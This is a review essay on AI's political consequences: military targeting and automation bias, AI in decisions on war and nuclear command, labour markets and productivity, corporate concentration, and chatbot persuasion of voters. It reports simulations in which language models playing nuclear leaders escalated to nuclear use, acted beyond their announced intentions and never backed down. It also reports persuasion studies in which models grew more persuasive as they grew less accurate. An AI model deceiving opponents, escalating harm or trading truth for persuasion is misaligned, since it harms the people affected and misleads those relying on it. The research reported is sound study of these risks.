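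Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and suggest how to act on it. The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System. Using it, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

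These figures describe speed and staffing but give little information about accuracy. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) finds it equally plausible in theory that AI helps armies tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and that it produces masses of wrong targets that nobody checks properly.

### Decisions too fast for the people in charge

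Shereshevsky worries most about the pace of targeting. He gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. An officer reviewing 50 targets in a ten-hour shift has 12 minutes for each, whereas the human-led process produces a new target only every three or four days.

The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or reach them all. Shereshevsky and another legal scholar, Yuval Shany, argue that AI removes much of the limit on what armies can find and reach. Destruction could then rise enormously even if every strike were lawful. Shereshevsky calls this a structural risk and acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. He does not know whether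 armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without AI, or would still strike as many targets as their analysts could find.

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that human judgement may become a formality when AI recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

Yet *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, argues persuasively that AI makes judgement more important. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning lowers the price of prediction, and when one ingredient of a product gets cheaper, the others become more valuable. If a system estimates an 80% chance that a van is carrying rockets, somebody still has to decide how much the rockets matter, how many civilian deaths would be too many, and whether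 80% is enough to act on.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that automation works well where the data are good and people agree on what they want, as in routine logistics, but badly in much of strategy, where the data are poor and the goals disputed. They also expect enemies to attack the data and confuse the people who interpret them, so they foresee wars full of uncertainty and organisational friction more than quick wars between robots. Their argument makes officers' loss of time to exercise judgement look worse, because that judgement is becoming more valuable.

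### What experiments show about automation bias

Experiments so far give little support to the common assumption in legal and ethical writing on military AI that soldiers will approve whatever the system recommends.

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Participants practised five times, then did ten rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested and whether the advice was right.

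How much people relied on the AI varied with how familiar they were with AI. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 19% among the least familiar, 29% at middling levels of familiarity and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But their measure also counts people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so it does not separate excessive reliance from sensible reliance.

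Kahn and colleagues separated the two in a later study. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Result | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
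|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first row understates the problem because it includes trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Even so, both groups erred much more often by ignoring good advice. Some of those errors may have come from ordinary confidence in their first answer rather than distrust of AI.

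Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets. It may have, but the cadets were also better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. The statistical analysis adjusts for this difference, but it cannot adjust for every difference between American cadets in 2025 and a nine-country sample in 2022.

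In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real conditions by building a replica of a military targeting system and testing it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of lethal decisions and also found signs that people may give an AI tool's data no weight.

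A reader of Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The study is also limited because it shows only that people trusted the AI less than they trusted a colleague, and they could have done so without checking either properly.

Automation bias may still occur in a real headquarters. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas an officer may work with the same system for months and find it right nearly every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Modern War Institute at West Point also warns of errors of omission, in which a leader fails to act because the system gave no recommendation. The aircraft task could not test for these. If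 an army's standing orders require staff to trust a system too much, the result may look like automation bias even when every operator is alert.

### Automated systems that provoke each other

Opposing automated systems can both work as designed and still start a fight that neither government wanted. If two online shops each program their website to charge slightly more than the other, prices can become absurd overnight without anyone at either shop deciding to raise them. Two armed patrol craft with automatic rules for answering a threat could escalate in much the same way, and faster than an officer could call them off.

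Human crews can break a cycle of escalation because they hesitate, feel fear, and can recognise a warning shot as a chance to back off. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which an encounter between autonomous underwater vehicles escalates into war, partly because a system cannot interpret a warning shot. Automatic responses to cyberattacks carry a similar risk.

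Deterrence also depends on guesses about how the other side will behave, and governments base those guesses on human fear and restraint. If a machine makes the next move, the guesses may be wrong. This is the most speculative of the three dangers, because the evidence for it comes from scenarios. It is also the hardest to settle with experiments on individual soldiers.

### From the battlefield to the war room

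Erskine, a political theorist at the Australian National University, and Miller, a security scholar at Harvard, think researchers and diplomats focus too much on weapons and targeting during war. They want more attention on the decision to go to war.

They see two ways AI could enter that decision. One is automated self-defence, where a government lets a system respond to an attack without waiting for approval, and the response itself starts a war. The other is decision support, where leaders still choose but rely on a system's predictions about the enemy or its recommendations.

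There are early signs of both supply and demand. Contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested a tool to predict Taliban attacks. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to make models available for American defence or intelligence work through partner companies. The partners advertised better planning and faster decisions. Erskine and Miller conclude that a more direct role for AI in decisions about war is "imminent and inevitable", though they admit that their proposal remains speculative. Trials and sales material show that agencies are interested, but a head of government could still refuse to consult such a system, so "inevitable" is too strong.

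Erskine and Miller group the problems into four "complications":

- Machines displace human judgement, which can cause unintended escalation and upset the assumptions behind deterrence.
- The people who use the systems may defer to them and lose skill, including the moral skill of making grave decisions. Contributors to their collection disagree about this. Renic fears that leaders will lose their sense of the tragedy of war, while Vold thinks a good system could narrow down the options and make up for human fatigue.
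- Nobody may be able to explain how a system reached its conclusion. A state that goes to war owes its citizens and other states a justification. Records of meetings help later inquiries hold leaders to account, and an AI system may leave nothing comparable.
- Whole institutions may change. Erskine and a colleague, Davis, argue that a state full of AI systems could become worse at learning and less responsive to criticism from abroad, and so less likely to respect international limits on the use of force.

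Their central fear is that leaders will be tempted to hand responsibility for important decisions to AI systems that only simulate judgement. They reject the idea that the danger lies in these systems escaping human control. A language model can write like a thoughtful adviser, so a president may assume that it has weighed the matter as an adviser would. A leader who follows its advice may also feel less to blame for the result.

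### Nuclear warning and command

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this in November 2024. Erskine and Miller welcome the consensus but doubt that it settles much. A president could keep sole authority to order a nuclear strike while relying almost entirely on information that AI systems had selected and summarised.

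Decision time is shortest when a warning system reports an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated the report as a false alarm, partly because he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles. An officer in his position today might find it harder to dismiss a warning accompanied by a fluent analysis of far more data than he could check.

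The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each could adopt its own AI tools. Erskine and Miller imagine a president who receives several conflicting AI assessments during a crisis and cannot audit any of them.

Erskine and Miller also share Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry that AI could make a government doubt whether its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. They think this doubt alone could be dangerous in a crisis, even though they do not expect AI to make a disarming attack possible in the foreseeable future.

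### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how AI models act when they play the leaders themselves. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash command two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

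In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, giving each nuclear-level move a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that made the move knew the escalation was unintended.

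| Model | Wins in games without a deadline | Wins in games with a deadline | Games in which it reached "tactical use" or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, through the accident rule |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.)

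Reports of the study differ on what the 95% figure measures because the paper uses it for two things. It states that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or forward deployments, in 95% of games, and later that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the first claim in its headline and later quotes Payne making the second.

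Both figures can be true, since the second counts a game if either side crossed the threshold. Payne's category of tactical use covers every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that only threaten a strategic attack. A player could choose either threat before any nuclear strike, so the share of games with actual nuclear strikes may be below 95%.

The models were reluctant to back down. None chose any of the eight concession or withdrawal options, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. The game's rules partly explain this. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and enough territory won the game. Players were told in one scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and in another that, faced with national annihilation, they had to consider all options.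 Any player, human or language model, that treats these statements as true has strong reasons to escalate.

The contrast between games with and without deadlines is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. A developer who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different stories, and several of those had higher stakes, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

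Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Newer models have replaced those used in both studies.

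Leo Keay offers a partial comparison in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. He thinks abstract games like Payne's reveal little about real escalation. His own simulations use detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and run hundreds of times under varying conditions. In them, a side tends to turn to nuclear weapons when it is about to lose the regional war, well before its survival as a state is in question. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and most games end in stalemate or bargaining. Keay reports that exercises with human players also pointed to imminent regional defeat as the most plausible moment for nuclear use.

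That agreement may only reflect what human strategists already believe, because Keay gives his models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames. He values such simulations for exploring the many ways a crisis could unfold and for finding weak assumptions. He does not treat the results as forecasts, and he wants people to keep making the decisions.

### Whether the models only simulate judgement

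Payne's results also bear on Erskine and Miller's claim that language models cannot deliberate, understand or exercise judgement. They write that the models always make things up, and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. This understates what current models can do. Models produce text by "predicting the next symbol", but this sets no obvious limit on how good the text can be. For example, a model can write a mathematical proof that a separate program checks line by line. If the proof passes, it is correct however the model arrived at it.

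In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted its opponents' moves fairly accurately. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further when they were high. Its opponents failed to adapt, and it won games, though some may still call its strategy simulated.

The models had serious weaknesses too. Before the final turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. It still predicted another threat, and lost when GPT-5.2 launched an all-out strike.

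The warning about responsibility applies even if the models reason well. Leaders will then have better reasons to defer to them and less practice at noticing their mistakes, but will still be accountable for the war.

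## Jobs, inequality and the power of AI companies

Political economists ask who gains from a new technology, who loses, and whether the losers can get a share of the gains. Employers have to listen to workers they need, and governments have often listened to those workers too. If AI makes large numbers of people easy to replace, those people could lose income and then political influence.

### How lost bargaining power becomes lost political power

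The economist Daron Acemoglu made this argument in his 2021 essay *Harms of AI*. Some of the harms come from control of information. When one person shares personal data, a company also learns about people who resemble them. Each person's data is worth little to the company because it can learn the same thing from someone else, so people give up their privacy for too little in return.

Acemoglu's main worry about work is that employers will replace people with machines that are barely better. The employer saves a little, the worker loses a lot, and the economy produces hardly any more. Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and supermarket self-checkout is one example. Employers can also use AI to watch staff more closely and pay them less, which moves money from workers to owners without producing anything.

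The political harm follows from the economic one. Workers won the vote and the welfare state partly because they could strike or riot, and the people in charge needed them back at work. Automation weakens that threat. Acemoglu admitted he had no conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or large. He blamed them on the way companies and governments were using AI, and wanted regulators to slow its use wherever the damage would be hard to undo.

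He has since described shared prosperity as the "main promise" that held liberal democracy together, according to Fortune (2026). In his account, that promise failed as the economy became postindustrial, and the centre-left stayed silent as inequality grew. If he is right, AI is arriving in democracies where the promise had already failed.

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson predicted in 2023 that AI would lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho explores a more extreme case, unlikely but disastrous, in which AI becomes as capable as people across most work. He describes three processes that could make the damage much worse.

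The first is economic concentration. Governments want growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. Such a company could punish a rival firm or a country by cutting off software that the target depends on.

The second is the end of mutual dependence between classes. A feudal lord was far richer than his tenants, but he still needed a steward, a blacksmith and a butler. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which cook, clean and farm for the family. The family sells nothing and pays no wages, so the state has no transactions to tax. The family also has little reason to support public schools or a basic income.

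The third is a decline in human skill. When Google DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode went from matching the median competitor to beating 85% of them, students had less reason to learn to code. If fewer students learn, AI looks better by comparison, firms automate more, and the next group of students has even less reason to learn.

Carvalho acknowledges that the first process depends on a few companies keeping their lead, and that they may not, given the cheap Chinese models. The second would still operate even if they lost it, because anyone with enough capital could use cheap AI to replace workers. But people who stop being useful to the rich would not necessarily lose their political protection. Pensioners cannot strike, yet democracies protect them well because they vote. Carvalho could reply that votes count only while powerful people have reasons to respect elections.

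Public finance may be one of those reasons. Carvalho told a banking conference that governments would rely more on the AI sector as labour taxes brought in less, according to National Technology News' *Oxford professor warns some AI risks are 'flying under the radar'*. Some oil states already depend on one industry for revenue and largely ignore their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

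Carvalho thinks loss of control over AI is a real danger, but he also asks who will control the people in charge of it.

### Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain

Whether any of this happens depends partly on how much work AI can do and how cheaply. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, estimated the effect on total factor productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which reduces the problem to one multiplication:

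productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

For example, if tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.5%.

Acemoglu began with an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value. Drawing on research on computer vision, he assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments on writing and customer support, AI had cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour accounted for about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so he put the total saving at 14.4% of their cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

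*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but left out the most important ways AI could affect it. If AI speeds up research, productivity could keep growing faster, and the essay suggests that even a modest change in how scientists work could double productivity growth. This objection has become stronger since 2024, because AI systems now do research themselves.

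### What AI has done to programmers' output

Acemoglu's inputs describe AI from 2023 or earlier. Programming offers the best evidence on newer systems, because software companies adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer went from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while those colleagues went from 10 to 12, the researchers would attribute three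 of the five extra pull requests to AI.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with practice. The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews came to cover more of the code than human reviews did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

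He and colleagues consider their result an upper bound for the industry, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use. Developers also chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

More code does not necessarily mean more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The researchers also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces had risen moderately, but total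 use of new apps had not increased.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with the idea of a weak link. Somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release, and extra code is of little use until they do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weight on code and human effort, shows how strong the limit is:

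final output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Before AI, both inputs equal 1, and so does output. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to only about 1.24. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it to only 1.26.

This is fairly good news for workers, because people at the bottleneck become more valuable. But the benefit lasts only as long as the work at the bottleneck requires people, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already automating reviews.

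These findings can be used to update Acemoglu's cost saving. If developers publish 1.3 times as many releases in the same time, the labour cost per release falls by 23%. If they make twice as many pull requests, the cost per pull request falls by 50%, and if they make 2.8 times as many commits, the cost per commit falls by 64%. The table multiplies each saving by Acemoglu's 53.5% labour share and includes results for larger shares of tasks, which are assumptions.

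| Assumptions | Share of tasks | Total cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| His tasks, saving from releases | 4.6% | 12.3% | 0.57% |
| All the tasks he thought AI could affect, saving from releases | 19.9% | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| The same tasks, saving from pull requests | 19.9% | 26.8% | 5.3% |
| Twice as many tasks, saving from commits | 39.8% | 34.4% | 13.7% |

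Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving still looks reasonable when measured by finished software. His estimate of the share of tasks affected holds up much less well, because AI can now do far more kinds of work than it could in 2023. A gain of several per cent therefore seems more plausible than 0.66%. The estimate in the last row is probably too high, since most extra commits never reach a user and other industries are behind software in adopting AI. The formula is also accurate only for fairly small changes and leaves out faster research.

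### Call centres and first jobs

None of these figures show who receives the gain. An employer whose staff become twice as productive can sell twice as much or dismiss half of them.

Call centres are an obvious place to look for dismissals, because chatbots can already answer routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) reports that the decline began in rich countries.

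Yet the Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes many call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and has kept growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Both trends can be real if AI makes it easier to move work abroad. When eBay introduced automatic translation of its listings about a decade ago, exports through the site rose by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that something similar might now be happening in call centres, because companies can trade labour more easily when software removes the language barrier. Some American workers may have lost their jobs to Filipino workers who use AI tools.

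AI still seldom seems to replace workers entirely. Cresta, a company that sells AI to call centres, found that AI settled only 9% of customer conversations on its own, while 76% involved both AI and a person.

The clearest damage so far is to people looking for their first job. Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept rising. The same split appears in customer support. Some of this may have nothing to do with AI, because 2022 was the end of a hiring boom and companies that cut back usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Nobody has published figures by age for the Philippines, so the same problem could exist there without being visible in total employment.

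The least experienced support workers gain the most from AI assistance. An employer may conclude that beginners are now worth hiring, or that it needs fewer of them. If employers cut back on hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced staff, because today's beginners will not have had the chance to learn. Carvalho fears a similar decline in skill, but one that starts with students who stop studying.

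### How AI exposure changes votes

Earlier waves of automation helped the far right. In places that lost jobs to industrial robots, voters moved towards far-right parties and economic nationalism. Workers tended to blame their insecurity on trade and immigration more than on machines.

AI seems to have had the opposite effect at first. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They measured demand for AI workers from millions of job advertisements. To separate the effect of AI from local politics, they used each county's existing mix of occupations to predict how strongly the AI boom after ChatGPT's release would affect it. A one-standard-deviation increase in demand for AI workers raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points.

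Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. Moderate voters noticed a better local economy and rewarded the president's party, then the Democrats. New jobs also attracted graduates, who lean Democratic. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

The result is surprisingly large, since one standard deviation meant only about a 0.1% increase in AI's share of vacancies. So few jobs could hardly move that many votes directly, and advertisements for AI jobs may partly mark places that were doing well for other reasons. The researchers allowed for robots, import competition and Covid-19, but could not rule out every other explanation. They also measured AI as a source of jobs, and places where it destroys jobs may vote differently. If voters were rewarding the party in power, a Republican president could benefit next time.

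Parties also lack a settled public opinion to respond to. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), many people fear losing their jobs to AI, but a majority seem optimistic about its overall impact. Models of which occupations are most at risk also differ widely, so workers who want to vote on the issue might not know whether their own jobs are threatened.

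### Using competition law against concentrated power

American regulators have judged mergers since the 1970s and 1980s mainly by whether they would raise prices or worsen products for consumers. Carvalho wants them to return to the older purpose of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which was to stop a few people from gaining too much economic and political power.

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merge, the index rises to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750, which would draw a regulator's attention. But if an AI company buys an electricity supplier, the index does not change in either market. Carvalho therefore suggests that regulators also map how much of the whole economy one person or company controls.

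He gives an example of how control can spread. An investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls 111 companies with a combined value of $300 billion, but has a claim to only about 30% of their profits. The investor's own purchase cost $51 billion, and the companies paid for the rest.

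Economists who oppose stricter rules argue that such rules would slow innovation, because large profits pay for expensive research. Carvalho accepts that they could slow it a lot, and wants regulators to leave successful companies alone unless those companies block competitors. Research in the tradition of the economist Joseph Schumpeter gives his position some support, since a company that gets too far ahead has less reason to keep innovating. Carvalho expects lobbying by the AI industry to be a bigger obstacle to stricter rules than any economic argument.

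In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu doubts that competition would be enough. Ten small AI companies might charge less than one giant, but employers would still be tempted to replace too many workers.

Carvalho also wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems, so that no American company could hold them to ransom. Yet several of the projects he lists, in Denmark, India and Japan, rely on chips from the American company Nvidia. To protect legislatures from capture by the rich, he would choose some members by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils. He concedes that these members would be less expert and less accountable to voters.

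### Taxes, bargaining rights, training and income support

Tax reform is meant to discourage so-so automation. In a 2020 study, Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110. After taxes of 25% and 5%, the worker costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the employer buys the machine, at a $10 loss to the economy.

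Opponents reply that higher taxes on machines would discourage useful investment, and that any tax definition of "robot" would also cover spreadsheets and dishwashers. A government can avoid both problems by cutting taxes on labour instead, but it must then replace the lost revenue. The more serious limitation is that taxes only affect the employer's choice when a worker and a machine cost about the same. If an AI system does the job for $20, far less than a worker would cost, the employer will choose it under either tax system.

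Bargaining rights would let workers negotiate over how an employer introduces AI as well as over pay. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI to write. The standard objection is that strong unions make labour more expensive and so give employers another reason to automate. Defenders of unions answer that a union with a say over the technology can push employers to choose tools that help its members. But a union has that influence only while the employer still needs its members, so unions have good reason to negotiate early.

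Many of the most exposed workers have no say in decisions about their jobs. HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back an arrangement with an offshore contractor after introducing AI. Hundreds of jobs disappeared without a formal layoff process at the bank because the workers were not its employees. In the United States, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act, still in committee in mid-2026, would require companies to notify the government before moving call center work abroad and deny federal grants and contracts to those that did. It would not help US workers replaced by software, and it could harm workers in Manila.

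Retraining is popular with politicians, but forecasters disagree so much about which jobs are at risk that nobody can be sure what to teach. Carvalho adds that workers who lost manual jobs in the past could move up to jobs that required more thought, whereas AI may leave workers no higher-level jobs to move into. Training people in their current jobs avoids some of the guesswork, though it does little for graduates who cannot get hired. The developers whom He and colleagues studied improved over months of using AI at work, which suggests that employers should give staff time to practise.

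Income support protects people whether or not they find another job. The obvious objection to a universal basic income is its cost. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost roughly $3.1 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of current federal spending. Supporters reply that taxes would recover much of this from people who do not need it, and that a richer economy could fund the rest.

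Carvalho's political objection is that people who live on a government payment and have no bargaining power depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the budget. One answer is to give citizens shares in a public fund, so that the money feels like their own property. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend is very popular, but the governor still cut it by about half in 2016, when oil revenue fell.

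## Elections, public information and state surveillance

People who live on public payments need to be able to vote out a government that cuts those payments. Political scientists see several ways AI could weaken that power. Campaigns could use chatbots to change opinions on a large scale. Almost anyone can now forge a recording of a candidate, and once voters know this, a politician caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. Between elections, police could use AI to track a government's opponents, and welfare offices could let software decide claims in ways that no official can explain.

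In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a chapter for the American Political Science Association's task force, Flanigan, Foos and colleagues (2026) sort political work the way labour economists sort jobs, into tasks that AI can take over, tasks it can help with and tasks it leaves unchanged. They find that AI speeds up the production of campaign material and can persuade people better than traditional methods, but that election offices mostly limit it to back-office work because it sometimes produces false information.

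### What a conversation with a chatbot can change

The best-known experiments on AI persuasion appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. More than 2,300 people took part, two months before the 2024 election, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

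A shift of 3.9 points is a movement on a 100-point scale, not the share of Trump voters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 still strongly prefers Trump. Participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect might differ in a real campaign.

The much larger *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models in Britain, with a combined sample of 76,977 people. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

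*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living, which neither of the studies above did. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

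| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups in the study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which partners had told them false things. A campaign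 that cares only about winning therefore has little reason to make its chatbot accurate.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If 5% of an electorate (an invented share) had one such conversation, average opinion across the whole electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points months later.

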